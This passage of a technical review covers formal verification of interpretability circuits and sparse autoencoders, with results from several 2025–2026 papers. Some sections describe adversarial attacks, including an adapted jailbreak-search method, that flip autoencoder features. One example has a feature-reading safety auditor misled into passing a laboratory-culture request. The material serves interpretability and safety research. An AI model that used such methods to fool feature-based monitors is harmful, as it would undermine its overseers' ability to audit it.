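Loose bounds can also cause false alarms because they include outputs that the network can't produce, as Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Running the network on the suspect input shows whether the violation is real. If it isn't, the verifier splits further until it has a proof, finds a real counterexample or runs out of time.

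α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and it came first in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition. The competition report, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, also describes two limits on what "proof" means here. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so verdicts very close to the boundary can depend on numerical details. The organisers also don't usually know the right answer in advance. If the tools disagree, a claimed proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A guarantee from such a tool therefore depends on its code being correct.

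### One network for the model and the circuit

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if

for all x in A: |m(C, x, z₀) − m(M, x)| ≤ δ

where z₀ is a fixed set of values for the signals outside the circuit, such as zeros. The precondition A is a union of balls around chosen images. A ball of radius ε contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. In the main experiments on image classifiers, m is only the logit of the image's correct class, not the whole output vector.

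A standard verifier checks one network, but this claim involves two, so Hadad and colleagues join the model to a copy of the circuit in what they call a siamese encoding. Both parts receive the same image. With ten classes, the joined network has 20 outputs, the model's ten logits followed by the circuit's ten. If the correct class is number 3, the verifier has to prove that outputs 3 and 13 never differ by more than δ. The tiny network above is joined this way, with a circuit identical to the model.

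Patching robustness concerns the signals outside the circuit. The image is now fixed, and the requirement is that

for each chosen image xⱼ and all x′ in B: |m(C, xⱼ, h(x′)) − m(M, xⱼ)| ≤ δ

where h(x′) stands for the activations outside the circuit when the full model runs on another image x′. The joined network for this case takes two images. One branch runs the full model on x′ and passes its outside activations to the other branch, which runs the circuit on xⱼ. The verifier varies x′ throughout the region B, so it checks every set of signals that an image in B can produce. Hadad and colleagues calculate the model's output on xⱼ beforehand, because it doesn't change. To prove both properties at once, they add a third branch.

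Later researchers may not have to build these joined networks by hand. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for stating properties, can express properties that involve several networks, which the old version could not.

### Searching with proofs

The search starts with the full model, which trivially agrees with itself, and goes through the components from the last layer to the first. For each component, the verifier tries to prove that the circuit would still meet the tolerance throughout A without it. The search removes the component if the verifier returns a proof, and keeps it if the verifier finds a counterexample or reaches the 45-second time limit. The final circuit meets the contract because the verifier has proved that each removal keeps the circuit within the tolerance.

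Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using a test instead of a proof. The test checked the gap only on the chosen images themselves, with no other points from the balls. They used four small networks:

- **MNIST:** a handwritten-digit classifier with 34 neurons (the paper's text and tables also give 31)
- **CIFAR-10:** a classifier of everyday objects and animals with 72 filters, each of which detects one pattern across the image
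- **GTSRB:** a classifier of German traffic signs with 48 filters
- **TaxiNet:** a network with 8 filters that estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from an image of the runway

For each classifier, they grouped test images that the network classified correctly into batches of three from the same class. They ran both searches on every batch and obtained one circuit per batch, for 100 batches on each dataset except GTSRB, which had 129. They then used the verifier to check whether the circuits found by testing also met the tolerance throughout the balls.

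| | Tested: size | Tested: share robust | Tested: time | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust and only slightly larger. Verification took about 18 to 41 seconds per component on average.

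The 100% figure follows from the method, because the search and the final evaluation use the same criterion. The low figures for the tested circuits are more informative, but the test was very weak because it checked only three points and ignored the rest of the balls. Testing random points from each ball, or searching for the worst points, might have produced more robust circuits with a small fraction of the computation that verification needs, but the experiments don't include such a comparison.

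The search method is probably another reason the tested circuits fail so often. It keeps removing components as long as the gap on the three images stays below δ, so it tends to stop when the gap is just under δ. A tiny change to an image can then push the gap above δ. On GTSRB, 72% of the tested circuits failed even though the radius was only 0.001 and the tolerance was 5.0. The study reports whether each circuit failed but not by how much, so a gap of 5.01 counts the same as a gap of 50.

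This suggests that a researcher could save computation by searching with tests at a stricter tolerance, such as 4 instead of 5, and running the verifier once on the result. If the proof succeeds, the guarantee is as good as one from the full certified search. Even without a stricter tolerance, nearly half of the tested CIFAR-10 circuits passed this final check.

### How much the guarantees cover

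Each certificate applies to three small balls. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004. The GTSRB radius of 0.001 is then a quarter of a step, so the ball contains no other image that an ordinary file could store. The radii for TaxiNet, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (0.005, 0.01 and 0.015) allow changes of up to one, two and three steps per pixel, respectively.

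The circuit is also specific to its three images rather than to a task such as recognising a 7. A different batch of sevens gives a different circuit, with its own certificate. It remains open whether one small circuit would work for all sevens, or for every seven a person might write.

Hadad and colleagues tested larger radii on MNIST. With a tolerance of 2.0, the certified circuit grew from 14.5 of the network's 34 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 28.8 at a radius of 0.05, where none of the tested circuits were robust. On TaxiNet, doubling the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the certified circuit. The model may really need more of its components over a larger region, or the bounds may become too loose for the verifier to prove that a component is unnecessary. The search keeps the component in either case, so the circuit's size doesn't show which explanation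 is correct.

The size of the certified circuit also depends on the tolerance δ. On MNIST at a radius of 0.01, the circuit had 22.0 neurons with δ = 0.5, 15.8 with δ = 2.0 and 12.3 with δ = 3.0. For TaxiNet, the main tolerance of 0.92 is the network's root mean squared error, so the circuit is allowed to differ from the network by about as much as the network typically differs from the truth.

The choice of output measure has a larger effect. A limit on the correct class's logit doesn't guarantee that the circuit chooses the correct class. Suppose the model's logits are 8 for "bird" and 5 for "plane". With a tolerance of 2, the circuit could have 7 for "bird" and 12 for "plane" and still meet the contract. Hadad and colleagues tried two other measures on MNIST, again at a radius of 0.01:

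| Requirement | Tested: size | Tested: share robust | Certified: size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class's logit within 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Winner keeps at least half its original lead over the runner-up | 5.2 | 73.0% | 12.0 |
| Every logit within 4.0 | 25.6 | 6.0% | 28.1 |

A contract on every logit lets a user carry properties from circuit to model, but even with a tolerance of 4.0, the circuit contained 83% of the neurons. A contract on the winning class's lead gives the smallest circuits, but it compares only two classes, so a third could overtake both. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore supports its main finding across several radii, tolerances and measures. Most of these variations are on MNIST and TaxiNet, the two cases with the fewest components.

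All four networks are small. Their published layer sizes imply between about 10,000 and 270,000 parameters, while GPT-2 small has about 124 million. Hadad and colleagues say that verification now routinely works for moderately large image networks but that transformers remain a major challenge. Text would also need a different kind of region, because a small change to a word's numerical representation usually doesn't produce another word.

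### Varying the surrounding signals

Hadad and colleagues compared their certified search for patching-robust circuits with searches that used zero ablation and mean ablation. They then checked all the circuits against every set of signals that images in a ball around xⱼ can produce.

| | Zero ablation: size | Zero ablation: share robust | Mean ablation: size | Mean ablation: share robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
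|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The CIFAR-10 circuits keep about 90% of the filters, probably because the tolerance there was only 0.1. A researcher can learn little from them about which parts of the network matter.

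The CIFAR-10 percentages are also less certain than the others. Hadad and colleagues excluded batches for which the verifier ran out of time on a zero- or mean-ablated circuit, which removed 31% of the CIFAR-10 batches. The published 46.4% robustness rate under zero ablation is consistent with 32 robust circuits out of the remaining 69, in which case the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 63%. In the main experiments on input robustness, timeouts affected at most 5% of batches.

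A more basic problem is that the replacement signals come from an almost identical image, which differs from the original by at most 0.01 per pixel on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. In resample ablation for language models, they come from a different sentence, which usually has a different answer. With balls this small, the contract is close to the trivial one, which any circuit passes because its surroundings are the full model's own signals on the same input.

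The results on MNIST fit this explanation. At a radius of 0.005, the certified search needed 11.3 neurons, fewer than the 19.9 and 19.2 in the circuits found with zero and mean ablation. At a radius of 0.05, it needed 23.2. In a separate MNIST experiment that required both kinds of robustness, one search returned an empty circuit that met the contract. Hadad and colleagues excluded this case from their results.

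### When a larger circuit is less faithful

One pair of traffic-sign circuits suggests that adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, even though the larger circuit contains more of the model. For a batch of roundabout signs, the circuit found by testing had 35 filters and wasn't robust, while the certified circuit had 26.

Hadad and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a model has three units and computes

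M(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x from 0 to 1, with zero ablation. The last unit alone gives x, which matches the model exactly. If the circuit also includes the first ReLU unit, the output becomes 2x, which is wrong by as much as 1. With all three units, the output is x again. The second ReLU unit cancels the first, so including only one of them creates an error. Leaving the Negative Name Movers out of a circuit in GPT-2 small can have a similar effect.

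On this example, the greedy search starts with all three units, finds that removing any one of them changes the output, and returns the whole network, although one unit would have been enough. It never tries removing the two ReLU units together. Repeating the search until no single removal succeeds doesn't help, and neither does a faster version that uses binary search.

Because of the same effect, merging certified circuits does not preserve their guarantees. If ten batches of sevens give ten circuits, their union contains all their components, but it has no certificate and could be less faithful than each of the ten.

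Hadad and colleagues prove that enlarging a circuit is safe under three conditions. First, the contract must require both kinds of robustness together, with the gap staying within δ for every image in A and every permitted set of surrounding signals. Second, the region B that supplies those signals must contain A. Third, if one image in B produces certain activations in some components, and another image in B produces certain activations in other components, then a single image in B must produce both sets.

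Before we move a component from the surroundings into the circuit, it can take any permitted value. Afterwards, it must take the value it computes from the image, which under these conditions was already permitted. Every output of the larger circuit is therefore also a possible output of the smaller one, so the worst gap can't increase. The greedy search then returns a circuit from which no group of components, of any size, can be removed without breaking the contract.

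The mixing condition is very strict. In a plain layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second's, so if we combine the first layer's activations from one image with the second layer's from another, usually no single image produces both. Read literally, the condition fails in such a network unless the second layer is constant throughout B. In the experiment on minimal circuits, Hadad and colleagues used radii of 0.01 for A and 0.012 for B, so B contains A, as required, but they don't report checking whether the signals mix freely.

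A researcher could recover the result by letting every signal from outside the circuit vary independently within a range computed by interval bound propagation. This range covers everything a component can output when its own inputs stay within their ranges, so moving the component into the circuit can't produce a value that wasn't already allowed. But fewer small circuits would pass with such wide ranges.

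If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, we can also calculate a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. A group of components is a blocking set if removing it from the full model breaks the contract. Every faithful circuit must then include at least one component from every blocking set, so it can be no smaller than the smallest set of components that does.

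Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST images, looking for blocking sets of up to three neurons. With 34 neurons, there are 6,579 such groups to check, and they ran the verifier in 14 parallel processes. In some cases, the greedy search had already found a circuit as small as the bound allows. These results depend on the assumption that a circuit that meets the contract still meets it when enlarged. They also depend on how the search treats timeouts, since a timeout doesn't show that a removal breaks the contract.

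### Proving that two networks are equivalent

Before anyone applied verifiers to circuits, engineers often compressed trained networks, for example by deleting weights so that they ran on cheaper devices, and wanted to know that the smaller network still behaved like the original. A circuit under zero ablation is a compressed copy of this kind. The usual requirement, called ε-equivalence, is that the outputs of two networks M₁ and M₂ differ by less than ε for every input in a region. This has the same form as input robustness, with ε in place of the tolerance δ.

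Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show that two networks aren't equivalent, but no known method can prove every true equivalence in polynomial time. No encoding, including the siamese one, avoids this difficulty.

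In practice, differential verification can still do much better than an ordinary verifier, which bounds the two halves of a joined network separately and accumulates approximation errors in both. Differential verification tracks the difference between the two networks directly, layer by layer. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) developed the approach for compressed networks, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) extended it with tighter bounds in a tool called VeryDiff. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares the two methods on two identical copies of a small network. Separate analysis bounds the difference between their outputs by [−1, 1], while differential analysis gives [0, 0].

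The calculation is simple for the linear part of each layer. Suppose the layer has weights W₁ in one network and W₂ in the other, and receives inputs y₁ and y₂. Leaving out the constant terms, the new difference is

W₁y₁ − W₂y₂ = W₁(y₁ − y₂) + (W₁ − W₂)y₂

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from earlier layers. The second adds the difference this layer introduces, which is zero wherever the weights are the same. In a zero-ablated circuit, the remaining components keep their original weights, so only the removed ones introduce new differences. The ReLU steps still need approximation if a unit is unstable in either network.

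Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with several earlier tools on ε-equivalence. VeryDiff was typically more than ten times as fast in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 times as fast in the other. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold.

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, and switching to a differential verifier might speed up their search or allow larger regions. The gain could be modest for very small circuits, because differential verification works best when the two networks have similar weights. MNIST circuits with 16 of 34 neurons leave out more than half the network. The CIFAR-10 circuits with 90% of the filters would be better candidates.

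Patching robustness is a less direct match because the two branches read different images. Fukuda and colleagues study a related question, whether one network's outputs stay close on any two similar inputs. Their method splits cases by the sign of the difference between two copies of a unit, instead of splitting on each copy separately. On 817 problems, including some on MNIST and traffic signs, it solved more than the methods they compared it with. It can still fail to prove a true property, since splitting on differences doesn't remove every approximation.

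### Equivalence where the model is confident

A user of a classifier may care more about the chosen class than the exact logits. Top-1 equivalence requires two networks to choose the same class for every input in the region. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding this is coNP-complete too, and found that differential verification doesn't help with it.

Suppose a verifier has shown that the circuit's lead for class 1 over class 2 differs from the model's by at most 0.5. If we know only that the model ranks class 1 higher, its lead could be 0.01 and the circuit's could be −0.49. The bound would still hold, but the circuit would rank class 2 higher. If the model's lead is at least 0.6, the circuit's is at least 0.1, so both rank class 1 higher.

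Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the model is confident. For a chosen confidence level γ of at least one half, the contract is

for all x in A: if M gives some class a probability of at least γ, then C chooses that class

If the model gives one class a probability of at least γ, every other class has at most 1 − γ. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the leading class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least ln(γ / (1 − γ)), or about 2.2 for γ = 0.9. The verifier can use this bound as a linear condition on the model's logits. VeryDiff certified more than four times as many of these properties as α,β-CROWN.

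The strictest MNIST certificate keeps each of the circuit's logits within 4.0 of the model's, so the circuit's lead could be 8.0 smaller. By the same formula, this certificate guarantees the same class only where the model's lead is above 8.0, which means a confidence above about 99.97%. With a tolerance of 1.0 on every logit, a confidence of about 88% would be enough.

A confidence condition could also let a circuit contract cover a region A much larger than a small ball, though γ would further limit the guarantee. Teuber and colleagues note that proving Top-1 equivalence over large parts of the input space is usually impossible, because compression nearly always changes some answers. Many of these changes probably occur on low-confidence inputs, which the condition excludes.

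The exclusion is a drawback for circuits because it removes many of the inputs on which they do worst. For example, a confidence-based contract for the published IOI circuit would probably leave out most of GPT-2 small's errors, because the model's margins on those inputs are often small. Checking whether a new input is covered would also require running the full model, which is acceptable if the circuit is meant to explain the model but not if it is meant to replace it.

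## What do adversarial inputs do to the gap between circuit and model?

Sampling bounds a circuit's failure rate only for inputs drawn from the test distribution, and an adversary can choose inputs from a different one. Let P be the test distribution, p the failure rate under P, and Q the distribution that users actually produce. Suppose no input is more than w times as likely under Q as under P. The failure rate under Q is the sum of Q(x) over the failing inputs. Each term is at most w × P(x), so

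failure rate under Q ≤ w × p

A failure rate of 0.3% in testing therefore allows 30% in use if w is 100.

The circuit that fails only on some necklace sentences reaches this bound exactly. When the share of necklace sentences rises from one in eight to one in two, w is 4, and the failure rate rises fourfold, from 0.125% to 0.5%.

No one can tighten the bound without knowing which inputs fail. For errors that either happen or don't, *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) gives the exact worst case as the smaller of 1 and p/α, where α is 1/w. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) describes how to build the distribution that reaches it by sorting the inputs from highest loss to lowest, then giving each the largest probability allowed until the total is 1. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, three of which fail, and w = 100, Q can give each input at most 10%, so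 the three failures can make up to 30% of what users send.

An adversary who knows one failing input can send only that input. Its probability rises from 1/1,000 to 1, so w is 1,000, the size of the list. The bound then allows a failure rate of 300%, which is no limit. For free text the list is astronomically long, and w is infinite if the test generator could never produce the adversary's input.

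A change of distribution can also be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies classifiers for tabular data, expresses the change in the error rate as an average over P of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1) × error(x). The error rate rises only if the change moves probability, on balance, towards inputs that fail. The circuit becomes more reliable, for example, if users stop writing about necklaces. But a tester rarely knows which way users will move, and Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to estimate failure rates too low to measure by sampling.

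Rare failures matter even if the distribution stays the same, because large-scale use makes them almost certain to happen eventually, as Parulekar and Liu point out. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a risk threshold as 1 − qⁿ, where q is the share of queries at or below the threshold. If 0.3% of queries exceed it, the chance that 1,000 queries include at least one is about 95%. The researchers tested this kind of forecast on 7,725 queries, using 30% to estimate the risks and the rest to stand in for deployment, and found it reliable at different thresholds. Both parts came from the same 309 questions, with 25 paraphrases each, so the test doesn't cover users who write their own questions to cause trouble.

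A worst-case contract doesn't depend on w. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the general result that the worst expected loss over all distributions on a set equals the worst loss at any single point of the set. An average can't exceed the largest value, and a distribution can put all its probability on the worst point. So if the gap is at most δ for every input in A, the failure rate is zero under every distribution on A, including one that an adversary chooses.

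An adversary can still choose an input outside the precondition A. For example, a contract for IOI sentences does not cover a prompt that ends with a string of random characters. Anyone who relies on the contract against hostile users therefore also needs a check that rejects inputs outside A.

### Sampled, searched and proven gaps

"Worst input" can mean the worst in a random sample, the worst that a search found, or the worst that exists. Despite its title, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* reports the worst in a random sample. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect even small changes to the input distribution to widen the gap between circuit and model. They ask, for example, what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give an atomic bomb.

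An optimised search calculates which small changes to an input would increase the gap between circuit and model, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. It can find inputs that a random sample would almost never contain, but it can also get stuck and miss inputs with a larger gap.

Any gap that sampling or search finds is real, so the true worst gap, δ*, is at least that large. A verifier works from the other side and proves that no input in the region has a gap above some value. Together they give

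largest gap found ≤ δ* ≤ smallest bound proven

A contract is false if its tolerance is below the gap the search found, and it holds if its tolerance is at or above the proven bound. For tolerances in between, the answer is not yet known. A better search could show that the contract is false, or a tighter proof could show that it holds.

### When the explanation moves and the model does not

Suppose a small change turns an input x into x′ and the circuit's output changes a lot. That alone doesn't break a faithfulness contract, because the model's output may have changed too. If the contract holds on both inputs, the circuit is within δ of the model before and after the change, so

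|m(C, x′) − m(C, x)| ≤ |m(M, x′) − m(M, x)| + 2δ

Under the contract, the circuit's logit difference can change by at most 2δ more than the model's. If δ = 0.5 and a paraphrase lowers the model's logit difference from 3.0 to 2.9 but the circuit's from 3.1 to 0.5, the contract is broken. If the paraphrase instead lowered the model's to −1.0 and the circuit's to −0.8, the contract would hold, and the circuit would correctly reflect the model's fragility.

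Researchers have tested this distinction most directly on replacement networks, which they train to imitate part of a model in a more readable form. Individual neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder takes the running total H at some layer, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and calculates a much longer list of features, 24,576 in the autoencoders studied here, of which only a few are active at once. It then tries to reconstruct H from the active features:

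features = φ(W_enc H + b_enc), reconstruction = W_dec × features + b_dec

The W's and b's are trained weights, and φ is a function such as ReLU that sets most features to zero. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. People or other language models label each feature from the text that activates it, and researchers often trace circuits through these features instead of through neurons. The replacement network limits how faithful such a circuit can be to the model.

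Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked the features of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 by changing a single token of a prompt. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding prompts that make models give harmful answers. Their version uses gradients to propose replacement tokens, tests a batch of them and keeps the one that changes the features most.

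On harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, changing one token left only about 20% to 30% of the most active features in common with the original prompt. In a second attack, one token nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated, harmless text. Attempts to switch individual features on or off succeeded for over 60% of the features, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off.

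To check whether the model had changed as well, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. The probe detected one broad property of the prompts, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. The attacks raised the share of prompts on which the probe missed the property by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that the explanation is fragile while the model stays semantically stable.

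The probe is coarse, though. Features are computed from activations, so the activations must have changed, and a probe for harmfulness would miss any change that left the request harmful. The researchers also assume that a one-token change alters the meaning only slightly, which isn't true when the change involves a word like "not". A search for the largest change in features would tend to pick such words if they were available.

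The most active features can change without an attack. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each prompt, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and these shared only about 66% to 73% of the most active features with the original. But none of the individually tracked features switched on or off.

These results don't show whether a faithfulness contract would fail, because Li and colleagues measured which features were active, not how well those features reconstructed H. An autoencoder could reconstruct the altered activations accurately with a different set of features. The contract would then hold, but anyone reading the feature labels would get a different explanation.

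### Three levels of paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured both the features and the reconstruction. They used nine published replacement networks for five models: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia text and picked a target word with many meanings in each. They then rewrote the text before the target in three ways:

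- **Minor:** replace one content word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database.
- **Medium:** replace every content word with a synonym.
- **Major:** have a language model rephrase the sentence while keeping the target word.

For each sentence, the experiment compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after an attack. Overlap again means the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so 1 means identical lists. The table gives the overlap at the worst layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

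| Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 autoencoder | 0.27 (0.37) | 0.06 (0.18) | 0.05 (0.13) |
| GPT-2 transcoder | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.45 (0.62) | 0.38 (0.54) |
| Gemma 2 autoencoder | 0.62 (0.78) | 0.35 (0.59) | 0.33 (0.54) |
| Gemma 2 transcoder | 0.46 (0.57) | 0.20 (0.33) | 0.20 (0.31) |
| Gemma 3 autoencoder | 0.55 (0.69) | 0.30 (0.49) | 0.30 (0.44) |
| Gemma 3 transcoder | 0.47 (0.67) | 0.18 (0.42) | 0.20 (0.38) |
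| Llama autoencoder | 0.54 (0.66) | 0.26 (0.45) | 0.33 (0.42) |
| Llama transcoder | 0.56 (0.64) | 0.25 (0.40) | 0.21 (0.35) |
| Qwen autoencoder | 0.37 (0.49) | 0.18 (0.29) | 0.12 (0.20) |

An overlap of 0.27 means about 8 or 9 of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means about 2 remain. The GPT-2 autoencoder is the most fragile of the nine, and the 73% and 95% drops that the paper highlights are its worst-layer figures.

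Ladner and Althoff ran the model on a sentence's paraphrases and recorded the activations at the target word. The lowest and highest values of each coordinate of the running total define a box. The attack searched this box, rather than activations from actual sentences, for the point that changes the top features most, using 200 gradient steps from each of four random starts. Most points in the box mix coordinates from several paraphrases, so possibly no text produces them. The 0.27 is therefore the lowest overlap the search found near a one-word change, and the overlap after a real synonym swap could be much higher.

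This also affects the paper's opening example, in which a safety auditor reads the features of a request to "culture" a laboratory sample. In the attack, four biology-related features drop out of the top eight, and the auditor would let the request pass. These features come from a point in the box around paraphrases such as "somebody" for "someone", found by a search aimed at suppressing those four features. The paper, however, presents the change as the effect of such a synonym. The example shows that a small region of activations contains very different explanations, but not that a user could reach them by changing one word.

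### A proven bound at each layer

A stable feature list is not enough to make a replacement network trustworthy. If an autoencoder activated the same harmless features on every input, its overlap would always be 1, whatever the model was doing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also define a contract on the reconstruction, which they call δ-equivalence. For an autoencoder at layer k it requires

for all H in ℋ_k: every coordinate of H − SAE(H) lies between −δ and δ

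where SAE(H) is the reconstruction and ℋ_k is a set of activations. For a transcoder, the difference is between the MLP's output and the transcoder's.

Ideally, ℋ_k would be computed from the prompt. For each word, one would take the convex hull of its synonyms' embeddings, the smallest region that contains them and every mixture of them, and then compute every activation that such inputs can cause at layer k. This would cover all combinations of synonyms without listing them. Ten words with five synonyms each allow about 60 million sentences. But bounds become very loose when a verifier carries them through many attention layers and MLPs, so Ladner and Althoff instead use the boxes built from sampled paraphrases.

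The guarantee thus starts at layer k, not at the prompt. It doesn't cover an unsampled paraphrase whose activation lies outside the box in even one coordinate. The contract specifies its box exactly, but nobody has proved that the box contains every paraphrase of the sentence. Ladner and Althoff also sketch a way to chain the layers together, but their current boxes are too small for it.

To prove a bound, they join the model's component and its replacement into one network that calculates their difference, much as Hadad and colleagues join a model and a circuit. The difficulty is the size of the feature layer, which has 24,576 dimensions. For a box of inputs, a verifier can calculate the exact range of each feature before the ReLU, then replace the ReLU with a straight line and an interval that covers the error. The autoencoder becomes one matrix multiplication plus an interval, so the verifier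 never has to store a set in the feature layer's dimensions. For GPT-2, this reduces the time and memory for that step by a factor of about 32. Subtracting the two components' matrices before applying them to the box also cancels their shared response to the input, although their error intervals still add up.

Verification took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed the steps that Ladner and Althoff added, but the guarantee still assumes that the underlying verifier, CORA, is correct.

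For GPT-2, they proved bounds for both kinds of replacement network at every layer. At layer 1, the typical bound for the autoencoder is below 1, and they note that the model's own running total varies by about as much between adversarial inputs. The gap grows in later layers until, in their view, the features can no longer be meaningfully interpreted. The gaps found by search grow as well, so looser proofs can't be the only cause. Some of the growth may reflect scale, because activations tend to get larger with depth and δ is an absolute limit.

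For the Llama autoencoder, search gives a lower bound on the largest gap in the box, and proof gives an upper bound. The autoencoder's activation function, TopK, keeps only the 32 largest features, so the verifier must determine which features could be among them anywhere in the box. The table gives medians at layer 1.

| Paraphrase level | Largest gap found | Smallest bound proven | Features that may or may not be kept |
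|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.055 | 0.225 | 5,336 |
| Medium | 0.097 | 0.727 | 100,559 |
| Major | 0.187 | 1.935 | 131,037 |

At the minor level, the median worst gap is between 0.055 and 0.225. At the major level, the proven bound is ten times the gap the search found, and for almost all of the 131,072 features, the verifier can't establish whether the model keeps or drops them. Either the search missed inputs with much larger gaps or the bound is far too cautious. Ladner and Althoff blame the cautious treatment of TopK, and report a similar problem with the Gemma autoencoders, whose activation function jumps from zero to a positive value.

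Even a tight δ wouldn't directly limit the error in the model's answer, because the bound applies to each coordinate separately and a later component can add up errors from many coordinates. If it gives each of GPT-2's 768 coordinates a weight of 0.1, errors of δ could add up to almost 77δ. Bounding the error in a logit difference requires a further proof about the later layers.

### Training for a smaller bound

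The published networks were trained only to reconstruct ordinary activations, so Ladner and Althoff retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 to do better throughout the boxes. One version added the worst points from a short search to its training data. Another used what they call verification-aware training, which applies the verifier's method to calculate the whole set of differences that a box of inputs could cause. Its training loss combined the size of that set with the ordinary reconstruction error.

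Verification-aware training cut the median proven bound by about 90%. The reported reduction in the volume of the error set, by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, is the same 90% cut compounded over 768 dimensions. The retrained autoencoder was also sparser, with 13.9 active features on an ordinary input instead of 74.4.

The bound is still large in absolute terms. In one run, the median bound after retraining was 50.5, and a quarter of the sentences had bounds above 870. For comparison, the boxes typically extend no more than about 0.7 from their centre in any coordinate.

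The improvement also depends on the size of the region. Ladner and Althoff repeated the test with boxes of the same radius in every coordinate and found these median bounds:

| Radius of the box | Original | Trained on searched points | Verification-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

At a radius of 0.01, both kinds of training nearly triple the bound. The region is so small that most of this is probably ordinary reconstruction error, which is higher in the retrained networks, though they have fewer unexpected errors further away. A researcher who only reads features on ordinary text may be better off with the original network. The figures for a radius of 0.5 are very rough because the procedure starts at δ = 100 and doubles it until a proof succeeds, with a limit of 12 attempts,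 so the 51,200 is just 100 doubled nine times.

Ladner and Althoff also tried LoRA, which takes less compute and restricts training to a small number of adjustable directions in the weights. With their default of 16 directions, the median bound was 135.8, and the reconstruction error on ordinary inputs was almost eight times that of full retraining.

### Features that provably survive

The verifier's ranges also guarantee that a feature in the top 20 stays there if fewer than 20 other features could reach its lowest value anywhere in the box. If s features are certain to stay, the overlap is at least s / (40 − s).

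After retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive, so the guaranteed overlap is about 0.05 to 0.08. This is barely better than for the original autoencoder, even though the proven reconstruction bound fell by 90%. Part of the reason may be that the survival test is pessimistic. It compares a feature's lowest value with the highest values of all its rivals, and these may not occur together at any point in the box.

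Ladner and Althoff instead attribute the poor survival to the model. GPT-2's next-token prediction changes for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model processes a paraphrase differently, a faithful autoencoder should show different features, and those differences would count as correct under a contract on the reconstruction.

The 21% figure alone doesn't settle the matter, because the prediction stays the same for the other 79% of paraphrases and the paper doesn't compare how well features survive in the two groups. The prediction can also change because of a tiny shift between two nearly equally likely tokens, or stay the same despite a large shift in the activations. One could test the paper's explanation by measuring feature overlap separately on the paraphrases for which the model's full output distribution barely changes. If the features still change there, the feature-based explanation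 is unstable in a way that the model's output isn't.

A contract could include that condition. For a chosen limit η on how far the model's output may move and a required overlap J, it would say

for all x, x′ in A: if the model's outputs on x and x′ differ by at most η, the feature lists on x and x′ overlap by at least J

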